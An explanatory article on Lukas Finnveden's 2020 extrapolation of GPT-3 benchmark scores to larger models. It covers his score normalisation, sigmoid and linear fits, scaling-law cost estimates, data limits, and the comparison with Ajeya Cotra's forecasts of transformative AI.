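# Extrapolating GPT-N Performance: Lukas Finnveden's 2020 Projection of Language Model Benchmark Scores

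## The question and the GPT-3 data

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and it can write by adding likely pieces one after another. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, the largest language model it had built, which raised the question of how much better a still larger one would be. Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate this in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong. He fitted trends to the test scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller models, then extended those trends to larger models that nobody had built yet, which he called "GPT-N".

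The post dates from December 2020. *December 2020 News* (2020), a Gwern.net newsletter, lists it among that month's links. Finnveden's 2023 index page also dates it to 2020 and links to two later posts on how the projections held up.

### What the scaling laws left open

Researchers measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measure training data in tokens, the pieces into which a program cuts text; an average word is roughly 1.4 tokens. They measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition. Training a model with N parameters for one pass over D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

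Training lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens of text it has not trained on. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. The fourth-smallest of OpenAI's eight models had a loss of about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the right token.

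Forecasting looked possible because loss falls so regularly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computing, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Under a power law, each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same percentage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for tokens, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by some 5% and doubling the data by some 6%, provided that nothing else is in short supply. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, then found similar curves for images, video and mathematical problems, but with an added constant, a floor that the loss approaches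 however large the model becomes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear, though a forecaster doesn't need to know it as long as the regularity holds.

Most people want to know what a language model can do, and a predicted loss of 1.7 doesn't show whether the next model will answer trivia questions correctly or add two numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the power law for loss continued over another two orders of magnitude of computing with only small deviations, and that models with lower loss scored better on a broad range of language tasks. But this result described models that already existed. The published scaling laws had no term for a test score, so Finnveden could not take his projections straight from them, as he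 explained at the start of his post.

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, covered the post in February 2021. Its reviewer said they had also been unsure how loss translates into the kind of progress that matters, and welcomed the post as an attempt to answer that question.

### Eight models, eleven kinds of test

Finnveden's data came from a table at the back of the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of the same basic design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested them all on the same benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly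 two or three times the size of the one before, but the largest is 13 times the size of the second largest.

OpenAI tested the models in several ways, and Finnveden used the few-shot results. In few-shot testing, the prompt contains solved examples, usually between 10 and 100, followed by the question, and the model's parameters stay fixed. Until then, the usual practice had been fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Few-shot testing is closer to asking one general model to learn a task from the prompt. The average few-shot score also rose faster with model size than the average score without examples.

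The scoring method depends on the test. For multiple-choice questions, the testers counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. When the model had to write an answer, they scored it by exact match, by F1 (which gives partial credit for overlapping words) or, for translation, by BLEU, which measures how far the output shares words and phrases with a human translation. So although Finnveden speaks of accuracy in percent, a few of the underlying numbers are not accuracies.

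He sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories, and there are also eleven groups of result charts in the paper's appendix. Several of them test what a model has absorbed or understood from text:

- Question answering asks for facts, with nothing to look them up in. One TriviaQA item wants the name of a 1961 commando film inspired by a wartime campaign in the Aegean (*The Guns of Navarone*).
- Reading comprehension supplies a paragraph and asks about it. Some items need a little arithmetic, such as how far a painting's price exceeded the estimate.
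- Cloze and completion tests ask for the last word of a passage or the most sensible ending to a story. This is close to what the models do in training, and they did well on it.
- Common-sense reasoning covers school science and everyday physics, for instance whether to cover a vacuum cleaner's nozzle with a hair net or a solid seal when searching a carpet for something small.
- Translation runs in both directions between English and French, German or Romanian.

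The Winograd category tests whether a model can work out who or what a pronoun refers to. In one item from the Winogrande benchmark, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Grammatically, "he" could be either of them, so the model has to infer that the one who woke up later had less time. SuperGLUE is a standard suite of eight language tests, and the SAT category consists of 374 analogy questions of the kind American college applicants used to answer.

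ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, one passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to weapons that act at a distance. The statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts that passage. ANLI is distinctive because its makers collected the questions in three rounds, each time training a language model on everything gathered so far and then paying people to write new questions that would fool it.

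OpenAI created the last two categories itself. Arithmetic has ten tests, from two-digit addition to five-digit subtraction, with 2,000 problems each. The scramble category has five tests in which the model must restore a distorted word, for example by turning "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably" or removing stray punctuation between the letters.

The few-shot scores below, all in percent, come from Brown and colleagues and give an idea of what Finnveden was working with.

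| Parameters | TriviaQA (facts) | LAMBADA (last word) | Winogrande (pronouns) | Two-digit addition | Removing stray characters | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 22.0 | 51.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 40.4 | 52.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 63.2 | 57.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 33.5 |
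| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 81.3 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 36.8 |

Single benchmarks are noisy, as the dip in the LAMBADA column shows. Some test questions also remained in the training text because OpenAI's filter for removing them had a bug, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged the effect of this contamination to be minimal on most benchmarks and marked the doubtful results with an asterisk, including those for the physics questions and the original Winograd set.

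### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw percentages from different tests are not comparable. A model that guesses blindly gets about 50% on Winogrande, where there are two options, 33% on ANLI, where there are three, and close to nothing on TriviaQA. Finnveden therefore rescaled everything:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Here "chance" is the score a model would get by answering at random, or by always giving the most common answer. A model that scores 70% on a four-option test with a maximum of 100% gets (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.6, which means it has covered 60% of the distance between chance and the maximum.

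Choosing the maximum score for each test took some guesswork. Where a human score was available, Finnveden assumed that the maximum was about 5% above it. People get 94% on Winogrande, so the maximum there would be about 99%, and the rise from 51.3% to 77.7% in the table becomes a rise from 0.03 to 0.57. The rule can't apply exactly to every test, since people already score 95.6% on the story-ending test HellaSwag and adding 5% would exceed 100%. For translation he found no good data and, by his own account somewhat arbitrarily, set the maximum at 55 BLEU, well above the 45.6 that the best specialised system in the GPT-3 paper scored from English to French.

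These guesses at the maximum scores matter little for the shape of the trends. A different maximum stretches or squeezes a curve vertically but doesn't move its zero point, and Finnveden thought the main effect of the procedure was to correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The guesses matter more for judging how far a score is from the ceiling. GPT-3 scored 39.2 BLEU from French to English, which is 0.71 of the way to a maximum of 55 but only 0.56 of the way to a maximum of 70. Finnveden said the normalisation was rough, so readings near the top of the scale are rough too.

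Finnveden also had to choose how to average the scores. The GPT-3 paper charts the mean score over 42 benchmarks, though Brown and colleagues warned against treating this mean as a rigorous measure. When Finnveden redrew the chart with loss on the horizontal axis, the average rose even more sharply at the end than in the original. Taken at face value, that would suggest that language models in general had begun to improve faster, and an extrapolation from it would have been very optimistic.

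Most of this acceleration came from counting each of the ten arithmetic tests as a separate benchmark. The eleven categories contain about 4.5 benchmarks each on average, so the arithmetic tests make up about a fifth of the total, and the largest model, GPT-3, improved suddenly on them. The 13-billion-parameter model scored about 50% on the two tests of two-digit sums and under 10% on the other eight, for a mean below 20%. GPT-3's mean over the ten was about 49%. A 30-point jump in a fifth of the benchmarks adds about 6 points to the overall average. If arithmetic instead counts as one of the eleven categories, the same jump adds less than 3 points.

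So Finnveden averaged within each category first and then across the categories, which made the upturn at the end much milder. He called this better but hardly ideal, because SuperGLUE, with its eight established tests, now counts no more than a single set of SAT analogies. It still seems right for his purpose, since the number of arithmetic tests OpenAI chose to write shouldn't influence a forecast of general language ability.

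### The pattern in the scores

After putting the scores on one scale, Finnveden plotted each category against the logarithm of the loss instead of model size, because training every model on 300 billion tokens had favoured the smaller ones. Most categories rose in fairly straight lines, at similar rates and with similar starting and finishing scores, which was surprising because pronoun puzzles, trivia and translation have little in common. He pointed out that part of the resemblance is a selection effect, since researchers pick benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for the models of the time. But earlier systems had mostly learned these tasks by fine-tuning, and he found it interesting that the new few-shot approach had not produced bigger differences between the categories.

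Arithmetic, scramble and ANLI did not fit. On the first two, the small models got almost nothing right and improved very little with size, until scores suddenly rose. Two-digit addition went from 12% to 56% to 100% over the last three models. GPT-3 is 13 times larger than the next model, so the data cannot show where between those two sizes most of the later rise happened. Some tests in these categories did not show this rise. No model could spell reversed words forwards, and GPT-3 scored 0.4%.

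Scores on ANLI rose even less with model size. All seven smaller models stayed near 33%, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-3 itself reached only 36.8% in the first round and 34.0% in the second. Its 40.2% in the third round was the only evidence of improvement, though it is hard to dismiss as noise, since Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1.2 points.

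## How the projection was built

Finnveden wanted to predict a model's benchmark scores from the compute used to train it. He first fitted curves that predict scores from loss, then used a published formula to predict loss from a model's size and data, and therefore from its compute. An error in either step carries through to the predicted score.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Extending the GPT-3 paper's plot of scores against model size would have been simpler, but it would probably understate how fast scores rise with size when a developer can choose the amount of data freely. Every model in that plot was trained on 300 billion tokens, whatever its size. By Finnveden's rule for the most efficient mix of size and data, the 125-million-parameter model needed only about 1.5 billion tokens, so it got about 200 times as many as was efficient, while GPT-3 needed about 313 billion and got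 slightly fewer. The extra data made the small models unusually good for their size, which flattens the trend.

Loss avoids this problem because it reflects both size and data. Finnveden read each model's loss off a chart in the GPT-3 paper and fitted the benchmark scores to it. The crucial assumption, stated in the appendix of *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, is that models with the same loss should do about equally well on benchmarks, whether they are small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on little. Finnveden was happy to assume this and hoped that deviations on single benchmarks would average out. Kaplan and colleagues had already provided some indirect support. They found that a model's loss on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as books or Wikipedia, depended almost entirely on its loss on the kind of text it had trained on, and not on how long it had trained. But that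 result concerns predicting text, which is quite different from answering questions.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested almost exactly the assumption Finnveden needed. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh text used once, on the same text repeated several times, or on a mixture of fresh text and machine-written paraphrases of it. They plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag, against loss. The runs fell on a single curve regardless of model size or kind of training. This is good evidence for the assumption, though six of OpenAI's eight models are larger than any model in the study.

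There is also evidence that a lower loss doesn't always mean better performance. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Some models with similar losses performed differently, and sometimes the model with the higher loss did better. One billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.609 with the usual weight decay and 2.706 with ten times as much, yet the second version did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

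These results conflict less than they appear to. Han and colleagues measured how well a model adapts to further training, whereas Finnveden used few-shot scores, which involve no further training. In Han and colleagues' data, lower loss still tended to go with better performance. OpenAI had built its eight models to the same basic design, so differences in training settings probably distorted Finnveden's original curve very little. Such differences are a bigger concern when someone places another company's model on that curve.

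Finnveden put loss on a logarithmic scale because it follows power laws in compute, parameters and tokens, which makes its logarithm a straight-line function of the logarithm of each. One horizontal axis can then show all four quantities. However, language is partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero and the straight line must eventually bend. Finnveden suspected that benchmark scores would keep improving with compute even if this happened soon. He thought loss and benchmark error would be more steadily related if each included only the part that training can remove.

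### Lines and sigmoids

He expected scores to trace some kind of S. A model starts at the level of guessing, improves at an accelerating rate as it assembles useful heuristics, and then slowly approaches the best achievable score. But with noisy data it is hard to tell where such a curve will bend until there are many points beyond the bend, and he didn't have them. So he fitted two simple shapes to the normalised scores, a straight line and a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at one half. The standard sigmoid of this kind is

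score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x measures how far loss has fallen on the logarithmic scale, m is the point at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. Near the top, each step along the axis removes the same share of the remaining error. Because the axis is logarithmic, this amounts to a power law: every doubling of compute cuts the remaining error by a fixed percentage. Finnveden considered this a natural way for scores to converge, since loss behaves similarly.

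The choice of curve matters a lot for high scores. If a line and a sigmoid cross at a score of 0.5 with the same slope, the distance along the axis from there to 0.9 is 1.4 times as long for the sigmoid, and the distance to 0.95 is 1.6 times as long. If going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 1,000 times more compute on the line, it takes about 13,000 times more on the sigmoid.

Finnveden thought the straight lines would predict that models pass 90% too early on most benchmarks, because progress would probably slow before then, though he wouldn't have been shocked if the lines stayed accurate up to that point. He preferred the sigmoids as a median guess. He thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it, since the score trends still looked straight and might stay that way until 80 or 90%, while a sigmoid starts to flatten at one half. He called this "really just speculation".

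A more basic objection is that a sigmoid is the wrong curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more flexible curve made of several power laws that join smoothly. A co-author commented under Finnveden's 2023 follow-up post that sigmoids don't extrapolate neural network performance accurately, and recommended the new curve. Finnveden replied with a rough version of the method: plot the logarithm of the distance still to go, find the last stretch where the points lie on a line, and extend that line. He worried that his data were much too noisy for this, because the forecast would depend on the last few points. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about one half.

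He also saw that the disagreement comes down to symmetry. A sigmoid is symmetrical, so if models rise quickly above chance on a benchmark, they must also approach the maximum quickly. The more flexible curve doesn't require this, and Finnveden found it plausible that early progress is a poor guide to late progress. Still, his worry about noise seems right for the 2020 data, because he had eight models and the formula of Caballero and colleagues has six parameters to fit even with a single bend, compared with two for the sigmoid.

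### The categories that did not fit

Scores on arithmetic, scramble and ANLI clearly did not follow straight lines, so Finnveden drew no linear trends for them, though he kept them in the overall average. He fitted sigmoids to arithmetic and scramble but made no projection for ANLI, where scores seemed to have only just started rising with GPT-3. He attributed the low ANLI scores to the adversarial way the questions were collected.

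Finnveden attributed the sudden jumps in arithmetic and scramble tasks to how narrow those tasks are. Once a model learns to add, it can get nearly every sum right. On this view, the jumps are some evidence that particular skills can appear suddenly, but weak evidence that performance across many different tasks will improve suddenly.

A commenter offered another explanation for the jumps. GPT-3's tokeniser merges frequent strings of characters into single tokens, so a number may reach the model whole or in arbitrary pieces. To add two numbers, the model first has to learn from examples which digits each token stands for, and scores jump once it does. The commenter predicted that if numbers were written as separate digits, or text were fed in as single characters, the curves would be much smoother and far smaller models would match GPT-3. If so, the jumps came more from the encoding than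 from the difficulty of the tasks. Under either explanation, anyone who had extrapolated from the seven smaller models would have missed most of the rise.

That problem has persisted since GPT-3. When small models score near zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, and a sigmoid fitted to their scores can predict almost any score for larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The sigmoid predicted a score close to 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%.

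Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by giving models varying amounts of help on the test. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, in another it sees the solution with some words masked, and in a third a stronger model with access to the solution influences each token the tested model writes. With help, even weak models score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fitted one sigmoid to model scale and amount of help together, then set the help to zero to forecast performance on the original test.

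They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest budget, the method with the stronger helper predicted that score to within 3 points, while an ordinary fit was 13 points too low. The ordinary fit was still 12 points too low with models up to 10²² FLOP included. Across all the model families and tests in the paper, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

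A predictable trend can exist even when scores are near zero, but finding it takes extra measurements. The method needs worked solutions and access to the models, and Finnveden had only the published scores. It also benefits from repeated training runs, but Finnveden had a single model of each size. On Delphi, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 with one run per budget instead of several.

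### From compute to loss

To attach a price to each level of loss, Finnveden used a formula from Kaplan and colleagues that combines the effects of parameters N and tokens D:

L(N, D) = [ (N_C / N)^(a_N / a_D) + D_C / D ]^(a_D)

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for a model that is too small and the second is the penalty for too little data. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, leaving the simple power law in N. The constants are a_N = 0.076, a_D = 0.103, N_C = 6.4 × 10¹³ parameters and D_C = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens. (The value of a_D differs a little from the 0.095 of the data-only law because Kaplan and colleagues fitted all four constants at once here.)

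Many combinations of N and D give the same loss, and Finnveden wanted the cheapest, meaning the one that minimises 6ND. Call the two terms x and y:

x = (N_C / N)^(a_N / a_D) and y = D_C / D

Fixing the loss fixes the sum x + y. Since N is proportional to x^(−a_D / a_N) and D to 1/y, making the product ND as small as possible means making x^(a_D / a_N) · y as large as possible. With a fixed sum, this happens when x / y = a_D / a_N. Putting N and D back in gives

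D = D_C · (a_D / a_N) · (N / N_C)^(a_N / a_D)

The last exponent is 0.076 / 0.103, or about 0.74. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about 5.5 times as many tokens, and training compute grows as N^1.74.

For a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters, N / N_C is 1/64, and raising that to the power 0.74 gives about 0.046. Multiplying by a_D / a_N, which is 1.36, and by D_C gives 1.1 × 10¹² tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.1 × 10¹², or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 22 times as much as GPT-3. The formula gives a loss of about 1.45, which corresponds to a typical probability of 23% for the right token.

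Returns diminish steeply along this path. Ten times the compute is enough to train a model 3.8 times as large on 2.7 times the data, which lowers the loss by just under 10%.

### Two laws that disagree

Kaplan and colleagues had also published a law that gives loss directly from compute, assuming unlimited data and the best choice of model size. This law contradicts their own findings about data when it is extended far enough.

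According to the compute law, loss falls as C^(−0.050), where C is compute. Most extra compute should go into larger models, with the number of tokens, D, growing only as about C^0.26. But when data are the limiting factor, loss falls as D^(−0.095), so data growing that slowly can reduce it only as about C^(−0.03). Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data can support. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two predictions cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, within a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in the text.

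Finnveden also looked at this conflict in terms of compute. A model must be trained on each token at least once, so 6ND is the least compute that can reach a given loss under the formula for N and D. The compute law gives a figure above this minimum for models with fewer than about a trillion parameters. For larger models, its figure falls below the minimum, which is impossible if the formula for N and D is right.

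The best explanation Finnveden knew of is that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer epochs, or passes over the data, before they stop improving. The compute law reflects this trend, which can't continue once a single pass is enough. Finnveden therefore assumed that beyond about a trillion parameters, models would train for one pass and the formula for N and D would hold, with training compute of 6ND.

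OpenAI used about six times the minimum compute that the formula gives for GPT-3's loss, which suggests how large the error could be. Finnveden attributed the gap to GPT-3 being small enough to need several passes over its data to benefit fully from it. If larger models took surprisingly long to reach the one-pass stage, he thought his cost estimates would be too low, though probably by no more than that factor of six. He also tried a slightly different set of constants from the same paper, which raised his compute estimates two to five times, and he treated this as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Errors of this size would matter for a budget but are small compared with an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. He admitted that something unpredictable might also happen where the two laws meet. In 2023 he replaced both with DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws.

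### Chaining the two steps

Finnveden's method of predicting loss first, and then predicting benchmark scores from loss, became common practice. Meta's researchers used a version of it for their Llama 3 models in 2024, with a sigmoid for the second step. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), an Apple study, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues examined whether predicting loss first is worthwhile.

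They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Several of these, including TriviaQA, LAMBADA and Winogrande, were also in Finnveden's data. For the comparison they fitted curves to runs with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used them to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Their direct method skips loss altogether. With Q for accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, it is

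−log(Q) = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. Against this they set two-step fits that used a line or a sigmoid to get from loss to accuracy, and also the curve of Caballero and colleagues fitted directly to compute. The errors below are averages over the benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column gives the mean absolute error, and the last one the root-mean-square error.

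| Method | Error on the larger models | Error on the runs used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, sigmoid | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Two steps, line | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Direct power law | 0.015 | 0.011 |

The two-step sigmoid missed by 4.7 percentage points on average, about three times as much as the direct power law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding, in which an error in the predicted loss grows when the second curve converts the loss into a score. They point to cases such as the science benchmark ARC Challenge, where the two-step sigmoid matched the existing runs better than the broken scaling law but still extrapolated worse. On average, though, the two-step curves also fitted the existing runs less closely, so compounding may not fully explain the larger error.

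In the table, the broken scaling law did far better than the two-step sigmoid, as the law's author had told Finnveden to expect, though part of that advantage may come from skipping the loss step. It had no clear edge over the simpler direct power law, since each gave the smaller error on six of the twelve benchmarks.

Finnveden could hardly have made a direct fit in 2020. The power law in compute assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which was 20 in Apple's main experiments. Across OpenAI's eight models, the ratio falls from 2,400 for the smallest to 1.7 for GPT-3. Krajewski and colleagues have a second formula for varying ratios, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, but estimating the token term requires models trained on different amounts of data, and OpenAI trained all eight on the same amount.

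## What was predicted about cost, automation and human-level AI

Finnveden concluded in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that near-optimal scores on the benchmarks would take at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute. He would have been somewhat surprised if a 100-fold increase were enough, but thought a further 100-fold increase might be. If developers simply kept scaling up the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not reach such scores by 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute. He warned that extrapolations become much less reliable the further they go, so the important predictions were shaky.

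### The price of near-optimal scores

Finnveden estimated training costs by assuming that a dollar buys 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. He took a figure from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and doubled it because he thought networks of GPT-3's type used their chips quite efficiently. At that price, $1 billion buys 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 800 times GPT-3's training compute, so training with three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 would cost roughly $1 billion.

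The table uses his price and his formula for the cheapest mix of size and data for larger models. The GPT-3 row gives that model's actual size and data. The last column starts from OpenAI's 2020 charge for GPT-3, one cent per 250 tokens, and assumes the cost rises in proportion to size.

| Training compute | Training cost at 2020 prices | Parameters | Tokens | Cost per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
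| GPT-3 | $1.3 million | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.006 cents |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion | 0.3 cents |
| 100,000 times GPT-3 | $130 billion | 130 trillion | 40 trillion | 4 cents |
| 1,000,000 times GPT-3 | $1.3 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion | 15 cents |

A few companies could already afford the thousandfold step, since $1 billion was close to DeepMind's yearly spending. The next step would have used up all of Google's cash, which Finnveden put at about $130 billion.

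He expected these prices to fall. Better software, after allowing for obstacles such as a shortage of data, might cut them about tenfold, from $100 billion to $1 trillion down to $10-100 billion. Five to ten years of cheaper hardware would cut them further, to $1-10 billion. The hardware estimate was uncertain because computing per dollar had improved tenfold every three or four years over the previous four or five decades, but only tenfold in total over the latest twelve years. Cotra's best guess was that it would improve tenfold every eight or nine years, and Finnveden thought specialised chips might speed this up.

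Later evidence suggests that his cost estimates were too high. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) concluded that she had underestimated computing per dollar in 2020 nearly tenfold, which implies about four times as much as even Finnveden's doubled figure. Software also improved faster than he expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient every year, which compounds to about 240-fold over five years. Finnveden had said that a 10-fold or 100-fold gain in that time would not surprise him, and his estimate included only a 10-fold gain.

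### Text and running costs

Larger models also need more text. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion tokens, enough for a model with about a trillion parameters. Finnveden went through the other places a developer might look:

- Other languages would perhaps double the supply.
- The rest of the web might hold 10 to 100 times more words, of lower quality on average.
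- Google had scanned over 40 million books, or about 4 trillion words of good text.
- Speech on YouTube came to only about a trillion words, but training on the video itself could add enormous amounts of less concentrated data.
- Some companies could use private emails and documents.

Finnveden found no conclusive argument that data wouldn't be a bottleneck. Still, he thought developers could collect at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl if there was enough economic interest. That would be enough for the thousandfold step in the table but not for the larger ones. Beyond that amount, he wouldn't have been shocked if lower-quality sources made training up to ten times more expensive.

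Running a very large model is also expensive. Under the table's assumptions, a model with about 31 trillion parameters would cost one cent per word to run. An employer pays about the same for someone who earns $10 an hour and reads or writes 15 words a minute, while freelance writers charged 3 to 30 cents per word. Finnveden thought this cost could seriously limit the use of such a model for small, menial tasks as long as it remained worse than people at everything.

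If developers use cheaper hardware to build larger models, the cost per word falls by less than the cost of computing. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper and a developer spends the same budget on ten times more training, the model grows 3.8-fold and the cost per word falls only by a factor of 2.7. Finnveden assumed that better hardware and algorithms together would cut running costs at least tenfold, and expected a near-optimal model to cost less than a cent per word.

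### What high scores would be good for

Finnveden was wary of reading much into any single benchmark. People judge a test by the reasoning they would use to solve it, but models often find statistical shortcuts, so researchers have solved many benchmarks surprisingly fast. A model fine-tuned to human level on one of these datasets wouldn't have impressed him much, but he would have been substantially more impressed by a single model that reached human level on almost all of them after at most 100 examples of each. So few examples leave less room for learning a dataset's quirks, and a model that could do all these tasks could probably do many others, including some that people would pay for.

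He took three examples of such paid work from Cotra's report: customer service and telemarketing; personal assistance, such as scheduling, booking restaurants and sending routine emails; and research assistance, such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing routine code. None of the benchmarks tested coding, but GPT-3 already did it well enough that he assumed it would improve in line with the rest.

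Finnveden thought near-optimal scores would be "more than sufficient" for automating this work, though companies might take years to put it into practice. He called the compute estimate a very shaky upper bound, because developers would presumably use the cheapest route to automation. With enough engineering, GPT-3-sized models might already have been able to do some of the tasks.

Finnveden expected much less outside these tasks. None of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman skill. It would also reveal little about whether a model could make long-term plans, understand particular people deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. His best guess was that such a model would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks and probably couldn't automate most economic activity. But he wanted people to prepare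 for the possibility that "some simple variation would be very capable".

### The comparison with Cotra's report

Finnveden saw another way in which the benchmarks could bear on human-level AI. Cotra's report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, a term Finnveden took to mean, roughly, AI that can do the vast majority of economically important tasks more cheaply than people. Her central model starts from the human brain:

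1. Estimate how many FLOP per second the brain performs, and add an order of magnitude because artificial networks may be less efficient.
2. Convert this into a number of parameters, using the current ratio between a network's size and the computation it does on about one second of data.
3. Use scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the cost of each sample, which grows with the task's effective horizon length.

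The effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network improved or worsened its performance on the task. For GPT-3 it is a single token, which a person takes about a quarter of a second to process. For a task such as learning how to learn, feedback might take hours or days. Finnveden suggested a horizon about 100,000 times as long as GPT-3's for such a task.

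In Cotra's model, a longer horizon makes training more expensive but doesn't change the number of parameters required. A network large enough for human-level performance on one-token tasks is therefore large enough for long tasks. So if near-optimal benchmark scores roughly correspond to human level on one-token tasks, Finnveden's extrapolation gives a guess at the size of a transformative model. The Alignment Newsletter put his figure at about 10¹⁵ parameters, which is a little above the range in the table and close to Cotra's median. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which are roughly analogous to parameters.

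Finnveden counted the match as some evidence that Cotra's median was about right. The newsletter's reviewer agreed, because one estimate was based on test scores and the other on the brain. The support was modest, since Cotra's 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters and Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent concept. He also thought the benchmarks could mislead in either direction. They cover only a small share of short tasks, all of them in language, so mastering them is easier than reaching human level on every short task. But researchers might find a much better way to reach that level than scaling up GPT-3. On balance, he thought his method was slightly more likely to overstate the required size than to understate it.

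The match became less convincing in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws showed that developers could reach the same loss with smaller models and more data. That lowers the size at which benchmark scores should approach their maximum. Cotra had derived her parameter count from the brain, so it didn't change, and she concluded that a model of that size would need more data than she had thought. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* suggested instead that brains may be much larger than an artificial network with plentiful data needs to be, because an animal would have to live twice as long to get twice as much experience.

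Cotra's original report centred on the 2050s and gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2022, she raised this to 35%, with 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She now thought automating most AI research would be transformative enough, since faster AI research would soon deliver the rest. This made it less important for a model to learn new skills efficiently, which she had expected to require long training horizons. She also gave significant weight to a scenario she called "GPT-N", in which training costs about as much as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. This is close to the case Finnveden examined.

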